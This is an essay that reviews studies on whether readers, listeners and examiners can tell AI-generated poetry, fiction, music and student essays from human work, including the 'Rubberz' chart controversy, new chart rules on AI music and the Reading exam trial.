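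Two expert poets compared the poems without knowing which was which. Both thought the human poem used a complex form to express a nuanced view, while the other offered bland platitudes in a simple, conventional form. Both identified the AI poem, which is why they scored 100% in Ramos's review.

Two people guessing at random would both be right one time in four. It would take five correct answers in a row to make luck an unlikely explanation, and even five experts reading the same pair would have tested only one poem by GPT-5. Holyoak also chose the experts and wrote the human entry. The experts' reasons are more informative than their score. They are close to Davis's complaints about a model nearly three years older, which suggests that asking for a poem without further instructions still produced the same sort of poem.

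More elaborate prompting can change that. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), Tohar, Hayat and Leshem ran a seven-month poetry workshop for GPT-4, a 2023 model. In each session they introduced a poetic principle, had the model draft poems, criticised the drafts and asked for revisions. The model then summarised the lesson for later use. It wrote in Hebrew and chose the pen name Naomi Efron. It learnt to write coherent free verse but never mastered consistent rhyme and metre, so Davis's rule would have missed its poems.

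Fifty humanities students and graduates each judged three of these poems and three by established poets. They labeled 54% of the human poems and 52% of the AI poems as human. Their average accuracy was 51%, with a 95% interval from 45% to 57%, so the experiment is too small to show that it was within five points of guessing. The researchers chose 18 poems from a batch of 30 to avoid near-duplicates and cover more topics, which is a milder form of selection than taking the best. The result shows what GPT-4 could do after months of coaching by people who know poetry, which is very different from what it does on request.

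Ordinary readers sometimes do much better with stories. In one study that Ramos reviewed, 576 Hungarian readers judged narrative texts and named the right author 66% of the time. This may be because models are trained on far less Hungarian than English, but they are also trained on little Hebrew.

### Fifty authors' styles

The most informative study of fiction, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), is a blind comparison with both kinds of reader, in which 28 writers competed with three AI models. Twenty-seven of the writers had completed or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual American degree for aspiring novelists, and the other had a doctorate in English. Several had book contracts or prizes.

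The researchers picked 50 acclaimed authors, from Virginia Woolf to Sally Rooney. For each author, they prepared a brief with twenty sample passages, a description of the author's style, and a summary of a further passage. The task was to write that further passage in the author's style, in 200 to 450 words. Three writers imitated each author, for $75 a passage and with no time limit. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all models from 2024, received the same briefs.

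The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately for each of 30 living authors, which means they trained it further on that author's books. They bought the books, cut them into passages, had GPT-4o describe the content of each passage, and trained the model to turn the descriptions back into the author's prose. They excluded from training the passage that the competitors had to write.

The 28 writers also served as judges, though never of their own work, alongside 131 college-educated people recruited online. Nobody told the judges that AI had written any of the passages. Three writers and five lay judges read each pair, and each group chose by majority vote. The table gives the share of pairs in which the majority chose the AI's passage.

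| Judges and question | Models with a prompt only (150 pairs) | Fine-tuned model (90 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers: which is better written? | 17.3% | 62.2% |
| Lay judges: which is better written? | 56.0% | 68.9% |
| Trained writers: which is closer to the author's style? | 28.0% | 81.1% |
| Lay judges: which is closer to the author's style? | 47.3% | 80.0% |

Lay judges consistently preferred the fine-tuned model's writing, though the paper's abstract states this of AI writing in general. When the model was only prompted, they preferred its writing in 56% of 150 pairs, which is compatible with no preference, and on style they leaned very slightly towards the human writers. They also agreed with one another little better than chance, while the trained writers agreed moderately well or better.

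The judges' explanations help explain the gap. Lay judges favored passages that flowed well and were easy to follow. One of them complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "unbearably long", although long sentences are typical of Wallace's style. The expert writers discussed the narrator's voice, the imagery and the characters' inner lives, and they marked passages down for over-explaining. Porter and Machery suspected the same contrast in poetry, and here the experts' judgments show the other side of it.

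The reversal after fine-tuning is large, but the two columns are not perfectly comparable. The first covers three models and 50 authors, and the second covers one model and 30 living authors from that list. The human writers were also imitating somebody else to a detailed brief, not doing their best original work, and a 450-word passage cannot show whether the AI could sustain a plot. Still, a swing of 45 percentage points among the same expert judges is too large for the change of authors to explain.

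Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that fine-tuning makes AI writing indistinguishable even to trained writers, but their own figures are evidence against this. If writers choose the AI's passage as the closer imitation in 81% of pairs, a judge who knew this could label most pairs correctly by asking which passage sounds more like Rooney. The writers did not know that the better imitation was usually the machine's. In an interview afterwards, one said they were "pretty horrified" and had expected to be better at recognising AI prose.

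*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, a 2025 paper by Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Dhillon on the same experiment, reported that a leading AI detector flagged 97% of the passages from prompted models but only 3% of those from fine-tuned ones. The paper estimated the median cost of fine-tuning and using the model at $81 per author, 99.7% less than a professional writer would typically earn for a comparable amount of text. This estimate excludes the work of turning passages into a publishable book.

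### Believing that a person wrote it

Readers' ratings also depend on who they think the author is. Porter and Machery's participants rated poems lower on 13 of the 14 qualities when the researchers told them the poems were by AI, whether or not this was true.

A 2026 study in the journal *Judgment and Decision Making* found the same with fiction. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. The researchers told each reader whether a person or AI had written the story, sometimes falsely. On average, readers rated the AI stories as more absorbing and better written than the human ones. Readers who believed a person had written their story gave higher ratings than those who believed AI had.

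About 280 people read each story, so the averages for these six stories are fairly precise. But the comparison between human and AI writing rests on only three stories of each kind, and adding readers would not change that. Readers might have rated three different human stories above the AI ones. The evidence for the effect of the label is stronger, because the researchers could attach either label to the same text.

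The Arizona Daily Star (2026) ran a news agency's report of the study under the headline "People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI". Ratings cannot show that, because a reader who has just heard that a person wrote a story has no reason to look for signs of AI, and may rate the story highly without considering whether AI wrote it.

Experiments that hold the text constant isolate the effect of labeling it as AI-written. Raj, a researcher interviewed in PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, used identical writing samples and changed only what people believed about the author. People rated the work lower when they thought AI had written it. Raj stressed that this result is not evidence of how good or bad AI writing is.

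Whether readers can tell AI writing from human writing may not predict much about what they will buy. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people the start of a short story and told some that a person had written it and others that AI had. Those told it was by AI judged it more harshly but were no less willing to give up money or time to read the ending.

The penalty does not appear in every study. In the second GPT-2 experiment, readers chose the human poem 64% of the time when they knew which poem was the machine's and 65% of the time when they did not. Both groups compared two poems side by side, and even the uninformed group knew that one was by AI. A label may matter less in a direct comparison than in a rating out of seven.

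AI fiction that readers prefer in a blind comparison may lose part of that advantage once its publisher discloses that AI wrote it, so forecasters can't rely on blind results alone to predict how the public will receive it.

### Prizes and best-sellers

The clearest public cases fall short of the best-seller milestone, which researchers surveyed in 2022 expected around 2032. In 2023 a story that the Chinese professor Shen Yang had generated with AI won a second prize in a regional science-fiction contest, but he had cut it from a draft about seven times as long. The Japanese novelist Rie Qudan won the Akutagawa Prize in 2024 for a book that she said took about 5% of its text straight from ChatGPT. In 2025 the Israeli publisher E-vrit released a book of Naomi Efron's poems, after its editor removed and reordered a few of them. The publisher charged nothing, but it knew the poems were AI-generated,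 so its acceptance was a weak test of whether they could pass as human work.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon note that AI-written books have also found readers on Amazon's Kindle store. Sales there are a harder test than acceptance by a friendly publisher, though a popular self-published book may sell a small fraction of the copies needed to make the *New York Times* bestseller list.

The lack of a famous AI-written work is weak evidence that AI could not write one. The writers most likely to succeed with AI prose have good reason to keep quiet about it because of how readers treat the AI label, and detection software missed nearly all the fine-tuned passages. Writers in the MFA study asked publishers to require disclosure. Without such a rule, forecasters who count only admitted cases will tend to date the milestone too late.

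## Can listeners tell AI music from human music?

Listeners are usually little better than chance at telling AI songs from human ones, although people who have played an instrument for years do better. In the summer of 2026, a song that the rapper Fenix Flexin made with help from an AI music generator reached number 58 on the *Billboard* Hot 100, the main US singles chart. By then the record industry was starting to exclude songs made mostly by AI from official charts in many countries, which changes what a milestone like "reach the Top 40" can measure.

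### EMI's Bach

In the 1980s the composer David Cope began writing Experiments in Musical Intelligence (EMI), a program that composes new pieces from short fragments of one composer's scores. It chooses each fragment to follow smoothly from the last. It also looks for patterns that recur across several of the composer's works and keeps them, because they make the result sound like that composer.

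In 1997 Steve Larson, a composer and Bach expert at the University of Oregon, proposed a contest between his music and EMI's. According to Vogt, Murray and Tong, an audience of music scholars, professionals and students heard one piece by Bach, one by EMI in Bach's style and one by Larson, then voted on which was which. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter reported that the audience took EMI's piece for the real Bach and Larson's for the computer's.

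These judges knew more about the music than most later ones, and they faced a harder comparison. Larson was also imitating Bach, so a piece that didn't sound like Bach wasn't necessarily the computer's. A pianist played all three pieces, so the sound didn't reveal which one was the computer's. But the test used only one piece from each composer, so it can't show how often EMI wrote something that good. A majority vote also doesn't show how many listeners were right.

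According to *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music*, a test like this can show that a program conforms to the standard of a particular style, but not that its music has artistic value. In EMI's case, Bach had already worked out the style and his scores supplied the fragments, so the vote could not show whether EMI would produce anything worth hearing without a great composer to copy.

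Passing also means less if the style is easy to imitate. Quartz's *You probably can't tell the difference*, an article about a later program called DeepBach, points out that Bach's chorales, his settings of Lutheran hymns, always have four parts, last about a minute and start from a simple tune. That leaves a program few chances to go wrong. The survey adds that a lay listener may not know what separates a Bach chorale from other classical music. A generic imitation could therefore fool that listener but not a church organist.

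The Oregon contest is still closer to the Taylor Swift milestone than any recent test, since it tested experienced listeners on the style of one named artist. But EMI only had to write notes, and a new Swift song also needs a voice and a finished recording.

### What the 97% figure means

The most widely quoted figure about AI music comes from a survey that the polling company Ipsos ran for the streaming service Deezer in October 2025. Deezer (2025) announced that 97% of the 9,000 participants, adults in eight countries, could not tell AI music from human music. Participants heard three tracks, two by AI and one by people, and said whether each was fully AI-generated. TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) reports that all three were rock and that the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy.

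O'Brien explained in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music*, an article for the technology site The Verge, that participants failed if they got any of the three tracks wrong. If all 9,000 had tossed a coin for each track, about 1,100 would be expected to pass, since the chance of getting all three right is one in eight. Only about 270 passed, so the 97 percent failure rate can't simply mean that they were guessing.

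A habit of answering "human" would explain the result. Listeners who heard no difference but called 80% of tracks human would be right about each AI track 20% of the time and about the human track 80% of the time. They would get all three right in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 3.2%, of cases, while still being right about 40% of individual tracks. When O'Brien played Deezer's three tracks to ten people, they were right 43% of the time, and one of them got all three. These results fit the explanation, but thirty answers are too few to confirm it.

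The other possibility is that one track misled nearly everyone. Several of O'Brien's listeners told him that one AI song was so obviously AI that they suspected a trap and answered that it was real. Deezer's announcement doesn't give results for each track, so both explanations remain possible.

The survey's figure is less reliable than the number of participants suggests, because they all judged the same three tracks. Deezer also has a commercial interest in the result, because it promotes its own software for detecting AI music. In August 2026, BGR's *AI-Generated Music Is Everywhere* still reported that the survey showed only 3% of listeners can tell the difference, which counts anyone who judged two of the three tracks correctly as unable to tell.

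### Random pairs and similar pairs

Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) ran a more careful test at the Universidade Federal de Minas Gerais in Brazil, described in *Echoes of Humanity*. They collected AI songs from a Reddit forum where people post music made with Suno, a commercial generator. The human songs came from a 2019 collection of music by independent artists on the website Jamendo, which dates from before such generators were on sale.

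Each listener heard four pairs of songs, each with one AI song and one human song. Two were random combinations from a pool of ten songs in five genres. The other two came from a list of ten pairs in which the two songs shared a genre and software had rated them as very similar. After each pair, listeners could name one song as AI, answer that both or neither were, or say that they couldn't tell.

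A fifth pair, included as an attention check, matched the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony with an AI song whose lyrics begin with a statement that it is not a human song. The researchers kept only the 308 people who knew the Beethoven, identified it correctly and had heard none of the other songs before. This probably removed some people who know little about music, so the public might do worse.

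Each pair of songs contained exactly one AI song, but listeners didn't know this. In 57% of their answers, they picked one song as the AI one. These picks were right 53% of the time when the songs were paired at random and 66% of the time when the two songs were similar. Over all their answers, listeners were right 34% of the time because, not knowing how the pairs were made, they also answered "both", "neither" or "can't tell".

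Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that listeners do no better than guessing on random pairs, where they were right 53% of the time. If listeners picked a song equally often in both kinds of pair, that figure comes from about 350 answers, so the range is roughly 48% to 58%, which is consistent with a modest skill. Under the usual model, a judge who is right on 66% of similar pairs would classify about 61% of single songs correctly. Lay viewers did about as well with pictures.

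Listeners found it easier to tell AI songs from human songs when the songs were similar. When a listener hears a metal song and then a pop ballad, the most obvious difference is the genre, which gives no information about the source. If both are pop songs, the differences are more likely to come from how they were made.

Figueiredo and colleagues argue that the similarity itself caused the improvement, but the similar pairs also contained different songs from the random pairs, and the AI songs in the similar pairs may just have been easier to spot. In simpler versions of the researchers' statistical model, the effect of similarity is clear, with a p-value of about 0.0005. When the model allows some pairs to be harder than others, the p-value rises to 0.10, above the usual 0.05 threshold. A repeat with a hundred pairs instead of ten would show whether similarity caused the improvement.

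The listeners also left 317 comments explaining their answers. Those who were right mentioned the voice, the sound and the technical quality of the recording more often than those who were wrong. One listener reported hearing air in the microphone on the p's and b's. Another thought the singers sounded robotic and couldn't hear them switch between head voice and chest voice.

Most of these clues are in the recording, so the Oregon audience, who heard a pianist play live, did not have them. Some of the clues may have little to do with AI. Figueiredo and colleagues could not control how the Jamendo artists recorded and mixed their songs, so a listener might recognise the human song because it sounds like a home recording. A band with better equipment would then be harder to identify as human, even if the AI had not changed.

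Figueiredo and colleagues also describe a blind comparison in which Grötschla and colleagues matched AI songs with songs by independent artists, and listeners generally preferred the AI ones. The AI songs were hand-curated, so some of the preference may reflect the researchers' choices.

### Do musicians do better?

Musicians seem to be better at telling AI music from human music. In *Echoes of Humanity*, people who had played an instrument for over ten years had 1.7 to 3.5 times the odds of answering correctly compared with people who had less than a year's experience, depending on which other traits the model included. A listener who would otherwise be right half the time would be right 63% to 78% of the time. Formal music education gave no such advantage, and older listeners did slightly worse.

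Listeners who knew about AI music services had 1.7 to 2.4 times the odds of correctly telling AI music from human music, nearly the same advantage as a decade of playing music. Similarly, in Alexander's picture test, people who regularly made or critiqued AI images scored almost as well as artists. If a milestone requires "experienced listeners", someone who has spent a year generating songs on Suno may be as good a judge as a violinist.

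Older tests had similar results. *A Comprehensive Survey for Evaluation Methodologies of AI-Generated Music* (2023) describes a test in which Ferreira and colleagues asked 117 people to distinguish human music from the output of five models. Listeners with more experience of classical music were right more often. The survey also cites a test in which 16 of 28 users (57%) recognised a computer's piece. If all 28 had guessed at random, 16 or more would have been right over a quarter of the time, so the result is very weak evidence that listeners can tell the difference.

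The main counterexample is the Oregon audience, which mistook EMI's music for Bach's despite its musical training. This was a single vote on three pieces, but it suggests that musicians lose much of their advantage when they have no recording to examine and must judge only the notes.

In an online test from October 2026, a music theorist and composer who posts as aug5thmusic offered sixteen one-minute baroque pieces, some by people and the rest by recent AI systems. According to *Art-ificial Intelligence?* (Koenfucius, 2026), participants guessed the source of each piece, stated how confident they were, rated the piece and said whether they recognised it. The last answer lets a tester account for pieces participants already knew, and the ratings show whether people attribute the pieces they like to humans.

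Koenfucius took the test but reports no overall results, so we can't yet use it to judge how well musicians do against the newest systems. The blogger, who loves baroque music but is no expert, recognised none of the pieces, found many of them unimpressive and labelled most of them AI, with low confidence. Chen and colleagues found the same link between liking a work and judging its origin in a study of pictures. Here that link would bias answers towards "AI", whereas a bias towards "human" probably lowered the scores in Deezer's survey.

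### "Rubberz"

Forecasters also use the music charts, because a song becomes a hit only if people choose to play it again, whereas a listening test lasts minutes and requires them to pay attention. AI acts had entered some of the smaller charts by late 2025. The German broadcaster DW reported that "Walk My Walk" by Breaking Rust, an entirely AI-generated act, reached number one on *Billboard*'s country digital song chart that November. That chart covers downloads in a single genre, so a song needs far fewer buyers to top it than to enter the Hot 100, which also counts streams and radio play.

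Fenix Flexin, a member of the Los Angeles rap group Shoreline Mafia, released "Rubberz", a synth-pop song with a vaguely British-sounding singer, on June 5, 2026. Listeners were already suspicious of the snippets he posted before its release. XXL's *Fenix Flexin's Viral Song 'Rubberz' Has People Convinced It's AI* quotes one who wanted to see a live performance before believing that the voice was his.

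Fenix Flexin and his producer, Purps On The Beat, denied that "Rubberz" was AI-generated. Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin Denies Viral Song "Rubberz" Is AI-Generated* (2026) covered the denial a week after the song's release. On June 20, illseed's *Is Fenix Flexin Using AI For "Rubberz" Hit?* (2026) reported that fans still disagreed about whether AI had been used. Meanwhile, the song kept gaining listeners and climbed to number 58.

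Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Seemingly Confirmed As AI-Generated By Treblo Exec* (2026) recounts the evidence, which came out in late July and early August. The hip-hop producer Medasin posted videos in which he easily reproduced the song's vocal style with Treblo, an AI music generator formerly called Sonauto. Treblo also gave him lyrical motifs that appear in "Rubberz", and the file name of one audio snippet of the song included "Sonauto". Fenix Flexin responded by posting a video of the song's stems, the separate tracks for voice, drums and other parts. He deleted it after Medasin showed that common software can split any finished song into stems.

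On August 3, Treblo released a classifier that detects its own output. Stereogum uploaded the song, and the result was "Very likely Treblo". Treblo says the tool's false-positive rate is below 1 in 10,000. One of its founders said that someone appeared to have used its model to find a sound that millions of people liked. Treblo had reason to welcome the publicity, but Medasin's evidence supported the same conclusion before the classifier existed.

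*So, Uh, One of the Songs of the Summer* (Catlin, 2026) reports that Fenix Flexin admitted on Instagram four days later that he had used AI. He maintained that AI had nothing to do with the recording process and defended it as a tool. Medasin thinks Fenix Flexin recorded his own voice over Treblo's output to make it look genuine. The finished track may therefore contain some human singing, but nobody outside the studio knows how much.

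Defector's *Fenix Flexin Puts Bankrolls On The Table And AI On The Charts* reports that Fenix Flexin's song peaked at 58 and calls it the first AI record on the Hot 100. No AI song appears to have reached the US Top 40 by early December 2026, although an artist who better hid the evidence of AI use could have done so unnoticed. In 2016, the researchers' averaged forecast for an AI song reaching the Top 40 was 2027, which could still be about right.

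Number 58 also reflects more than the song itself. Fenix Flexin already had a following, and Gazetteer SF's *How San Francisco gave 'Rubberz' its bounce* credits the independent label Empire with helping to make it a hit. The argument over AI probably brought in curious listeners too. But most hits benefit from fame and marketing, so the same doubt applies to human songs.

Euronews' *'You can smell the wires'* (2026) presents "Rubberz" as definitive proof that fans and artists can tell when music is AI-generated. Early suspicions that the song was AI-generated were correct, but they give only a rough idea of how often listeners detect AI music, because millions of people who played the song never posted an opinion. They also don't show how many human songs the same people have wrongly called AI-generated.

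"Rubberz" shows that a song's popularity doesn't depend on passing an identification test, since it rose up the chart even though many listeners thought AI had made it. In Deezer's survey, 40% of streaming users said they would skip a fully AI-generated song without listening. A forecaster who relied on that answer might have expected "Rubberz" to fail once the rumours spread.

### The charts change their rules

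In January 2026 the Swedish branch of IFPI, the international trade body for record companies, barred "Jag vet, du är inte min" by the AI artist Jacub from Sweden's chart on the grounds that it was mainly AI-generated. The team behind the song replied that it came from human songwriters and producers with a clear artistic vision, which defended the writing although the objection was to the recording. Steve Canfield recounts the dispute in his Hypebot opinion piece *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026).

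On July 30 IFPI introduced common principles for the official charts that it runs in Southeast Asia, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America. It also started work with its national groups to extend them to about twenty more. A recording made with generative AI now qualifies only under three conditions:

- the AI service was lawful and had authorisation
- the track is "substantially human made"
- nothing suggests that anyone manipulated the streams or the chart

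Chart compilers can apply the second condition using labels that eight music organisations proposed on July 10. A capital "AI" marks a track whose lead vocal, key instrumental part or entire recording came from a model. A lower-case "ai" marks a human performance in which a model was used for some expressive element.

Australia followed with the chart dated August 31. ARIA (2026), the country's recording industry association, excludes wholly AI-generated tracks but admits recordings in which AI plays a supporting role. It can later remove a song, adjust chart positions and ask for a number-one award back. Artists can contest an exclusion and submit evidence. According to DW's *Australia's music chart bars fully AI-generated music* (2026), the rule treats a song as AI-generated if AI creates all of its creative elements or the main ones.

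These rules have some public support. In Deezer's survey, 52% of respondents said fully AI-generated songs should not appear in the main charts alongside human ones, and 11% wanted the charts to treat both equally.

*Billboard* uses Deezer's detector to identify AI tracks on its charts, Canfield reports. The detector looks for traces that generators leave in the audio. Deezer says it recognises fully AI-generated music from the most widely used generators, including Suno and Udio, and that engineers can extend it to others if they have examples to train on. Treblo's classifier detects only music made with Treblo.

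Songs that mix human and AI elements are harder to classify. Deezer's research director, Manuel Moussallam, told O'Brien that they are a grey area and that everyone involved has to be open about them. Resampling a song to 22.05 kHz, a minor change that anyone can make, also fooled one commercial detector, so an artist who wanted to hide an AI hit could try that as well as false stems.

No detector can show who wrote a song, because the sound of a chord progression doesn't reveal who composed it. The July labels don't cover lyrics or composition. Canfield notes that Apple Music had introduced a tag for AI composition four months earlier, so the industry could have included one.

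### What remains of "reach the Top 40"

The table sets four kinds of song against the new rules and the Top 40 milestone, which calls for a complete audio file.

| Kind of song | July 2026 label | Eligible under the new principles? | Would it meet the milestone by charting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI generates the whole recording | "AI" | No | Yes |
| AI sings the lead over human musicians | "AI" | Probably not | Arguable |
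| People perform and AI alters some element | "ai" | Yes | No |
| People perform a song that AI wrote | None | Probably | No, since AI did not make the audio |

The new principles exclude the songs that would clearly meet the milestone and leave only songs that would not. As in art contests that ban AI work, a fully AI-generated song can get onto the chart only if its makers hide how they made it or the compilers make a mistake. The chart then measures both whether people want to hear the song and whether its makers can get past a detector and a committee.

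A forecaster who sees no AI song in these charts can therefore conclude almost nothing about what AI music can do. The US milestone is more informative for now, because "Rubberz" entered the Hot 100 and *Billboard*'s detector makes an undisclosed AI hit more likely to be discovered. If *Billboard* adopted IFPI's principles, the milestone could suddenly become much harder to reach without any change in the technology.

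Removing songs from a chart retroactively also makes forecasting questions harder to resolve. Suppose a song enters a national Top 40 in March, a forecasting site resolves its question as yes, and the compilers delete the song in May after new evidence about its vocals. The official chart would then show no AI song, so the question's rules would have to specify whether the original or the corrected chart counts.

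The milestone's wording avoids part of this difficulty, because a song can be "good enough" to chart even if the rules exclude it. A grader could compare the banned song's streams and sales with those of that week's number 40 song. The comparison would be imperfect because Deezer, for example, removes fully AI-generated songs from its recommendations, which reduces their plays. The grader would have to estimate how many people would have heard the song if it had been recommended normally.

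## Can examiners tell AI essays from students' essays?

Examiners who mark in the ordinary way rarely notice when AI has written a script. In the summer of 2023, researchers put 63 exam scripts by GPT-4 through the University of Reading's normal marking, and the markers flagged four. Readers who know they are looking for AI do somewhat better, but most still make too many mistakes for their judgement alone to justify accusing a student.

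An exam is an unusually strong acceptance test. Music charts reward fame and marketing as well as the song, but examiners don't know whose script they are reading. They are experts in the subject, and the university pays them to read closely and follow written criteria. If nobody tells them about the test, they have no reason to mark differently from usual. Their grades also show where the AI's work falls among hundreds of human scripts. This is more useful to a forecaster than knowing that the AI passed, because most students pass.

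### The Reading trial

In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) created accounts for 33 fake students and submitted AI-written exam answers in five modules of the University of Reading's psychology degree. Students took these exams at home and could use books and the internet, but university rules barred them from using AI. Three modules asked for four short answers of up to 200 words each, and the other two asked for a 1,500-word essay. About 5% of the scripts came from the fake students, and the other 1,134 came from real students.

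The researchers used simple prompts that gave GPT-4 the question, asked for references to academic literature and set a length. GPT-4 was bad at keeping to lengths, so they asked for 160 words to get about 200, and told it to continue when an essay stopped short. They removed stray reference lists and formatted the essays, but otherwise changed nothing. When several fake students had to answer the same question, they pressed "regenerate" and used the results without choosing among them.

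The researchers gave GPT-4 substantial help on one question, which asked students to find a well-designed object and explain why its design was good. They chose the object themselves, a revolving door with push plates, and asked GPT-4 only for the explanation.

The markers were academic staff and trained PhD students. None of them knew about the trial, which did not need their consent because the university had approved it as quality assurance. A moderator reviewed a random sample of scripts, plus any that had failed or that a marker had flagged.

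Markers flagged four of the 63 AI scripts for suspected poor practice or misconduct, and only two of the flags mentioned AI. The widely reported figure that 94% went undetected counts all four flags as detections. With so few scripts, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.5% to 15%. All four flags were on short-answer scripts and none on the 17 essays, but this would happen more than a quarter of the time even if markers were equally likely to flag either type.

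### Why so few flags

The markers knew about ChatGPT, which was in the news daily. The department had advised them to look out for answers that seemed too good to be true, material from outside the course, and references that didn't support the claims. Some markers ran exam questions through ChatGPT to compare its answers with suspicious scripts.

But nobody asked the markers whether AI had written each script. A detection counted only if a marker was suspicious enough to report a student, which could have serious consequences. Even a skilled marker who is that cautious will miss nearly all the AI scripts. The trial therefore shows how often AI scripts get through the system, which is what a university needs to know, but not how well the markers could have done in an identification test.

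Calculating the markers' sensitivity would also require knowing what share of human scripts they flagged, and nobody knows which scripts were human. Students sat the exams unsupervised a few months after GPT-4's release, and Scarfe and colleagues think it very likely that markers also graded AI answers from real students without noticing. The University of Glasgow logged more than 150,000 connections to ChatGPT between May and August 2023.

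### The grades

The AI scripts earned higher grades than the students' in four of the five modules. British universities sort marks into classes, mostly ten points wide, and the AI's average advantage was just over half a class. In one first-year module, the advantage was nearly a full class. 16% of student scripts scored above the AI's median for the same module.

Scarfe and colleagues also report an 83.4% chance that the AI scripts would outperform the students'. For each module, they randomly drew as many student scripts as there were AI scripts, compared the two medians, and repeated this 100,000 times. The AI median was higher nearly every time in four modules but only 19% of the time in the final-year module. The overall figure matches the average of the five results, so three final-year AI scripts account for almost all of the shortfall from 100%. The figure also applies to groups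 of scripts, and a single AI script would beat a single student's less often.

MyJoyOnline, a news site, reported that humans scored better in the third-year exams. The researchers said this was consistent with AI's difficulty with abstract reasoning, but warned against reading much into three scripts. Three ordinary student scripts would have a median that low about one time in five, so the result is weak evidence that GPT-4 was worse than final-year students. Models have since become much better at abstract reasoning, so a forecaster should not count on this weakness even if it was real.

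The comparison with students has the same flaw as the detection rate, because some of the students may have used AI. If their AI answers were as good as the researchers', GPT-4's lead over unaided students was larger than the trial shows. But students may have made their AI answers worse by editing them.

Researchers can avoid this problem by taking the human scripts from supervised exams. *Generative AI performance in core undergraduate mathematics* (2025) covers all eight written exams from the first year of a British mathematics degree in 2024–25, which students sat without notes. The researchers generated several AI answers to each of the 33 questions, transcribed them, and had them marked blind alongside the students' scripts. They then combined the answers into many simulated exam entries to show how much an AI candidate's total could vary by luck.

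That design measures grades, not whether markers notice AI work. No university seems to have published a repeat of the covert trial with a model newer than GPT-4. A repeat would need the university's permission, fake accounts and money for extra marking. Staff who have heard about Reading would also probably be more suspicious. The 94% figure therefore comes from a 2023 model, and the researchers did not edit its text. They expected real cheating to be harder to spot, because students can revise their prompts and rewrite the answers.

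### When examiners know that they should look

Judges in an identification test don't need to be certain enough to accuse anyone. *Do teachers spot AI?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, in which 89 novice and 200 experienced teachers tried to find ChatGPT's texts among student essays. Neither group could do it, though there were some signs that experience made judgements more accurate. Both groups were overconfident.

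Two newer tests in Ramos's review used similar material. In one, Šindlerová, Vejvodová and Rohlíková (2026) gave 60 trainee teachers human essays and AI essays that imitated the work of 17-year-olds. The trainees were right 49.9% of the time. If they all judged the same number of essays, each must have judged at least 12 to produce that average, for a total of at least 720 judgements. With 720 independent judgements, the 90% interval would be about 47% to 53%, narrow enough to show that accuracy was within five points of chance. So this may be one of the few tests in which the judges were close to guessing, although they had not yet qualified as teachers.

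Fiedler and Döpke (2025) asked 63 experienced university lecturers to identify AI and human excerpts written in the style of German theses. The lecturers recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones, which shows slight skill but is a poor basis for accusations. If 20 students in a class of 100 submitted AI essays, lecturers with these rates would correctly accuse about 11 of them and wrongly accuse about 29 of the 80 who wrote their own. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) warns that an overconfident teacher may accuse students unjustly. A marker who flags almost nobody, as at Reading, avoids most of these injustices but misses nearly all the AI work.

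Special instructions may help examiners tell AI essays from students' essays. In the experiment *DEDICAITE*, scholars judged whether a student or ChatGPT had written a text. Scholars from outside the humanities were right 75% of the time with the instructions and 59% without them. Practice with AI writing also matters, and the readers who use these systems most should be considered separately.

### Admissions readers

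Universities also judge applicants by their personal statements, short essays about their lives and motives. In *Death of the Personal Statement*, Vaccaro, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested whether 17 people who read medical school applications could tell human statements from AI ones. The human statements dated from 2019, before students had chatbots, and ChatGPT wrote its versions from summaries of them. The readers correctly identified whether a person or ChatGPT had written the statement in 56% of 325 judgements, just above chance, while the detection program ZeroGPT was right 91% of the time. The readers gave the AI statements a higher average score, 5.02 out of 7 against 4.67, and were more likely to believe that a person had written a statement they scored highly.

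Goodman, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Human or Machine?*, had a very different result. Two raters read 50 statements by applicants to a physical therapy programme and 50 by Google's Gemini. One rater made three mistakes (97% accuracy) and the other made one (99%). Their agreement score (a kappa of 0.92) implies that they disagreed on four statements, so no statement fooled both of them.

Examiners' success at spotting AI essays probably depends on which chatbot wrote them. Lum, Guntupalli and colleagues (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Fool Residency Selection Committees?*, gave 15 real personal statements to both ChatGPT and Google's Bard (later renamed Gemini) and asked each for 15 new ones. Members of committees that select trainee surgeons then judged all 45. They caught 90% of Bard's statements but only 44% of ChatGPT's, and rated Bard's worse on all 13 qualities, including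 grammar and originality. The reviewers said the AI statements were generic and lacked real-life examples. Lum and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's were harder to spot because they contained personal details.

This fits the other two tests. Vaccaro's ChatGPT had summaries of real lives to work from, so its statements could be specific. If Goodman's team gave Gemini no such material, its statements would have been vague and easy to recognise. Goodman's raters may also have been comparing Gemini with rougher human writing, because Goodman's applicants had not enrolled in the programme, while each of Lum's real statements had earned at least one interview. Practice is a less likely explanation, because Lum's reviewers did not improve as they read more statements.

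| Readers | AI texts | AI texts recognised | Human texts recognised | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecturers (Fiedler and Döpke) | German thesis excerpts | 57% | 64% | 0.5 |
| Scholars (*DEDICAITE*) | ChatGPT's versions of student texts | 58% | 72% | 0.8 |
| Surgical selectors (Lum and colleagues) | ChatGPT statements | 44% | 88% | 1.0 |
| Surgical selectors (Lum and colleagues) | Bard statements | 90% | 88% | 2.4 |

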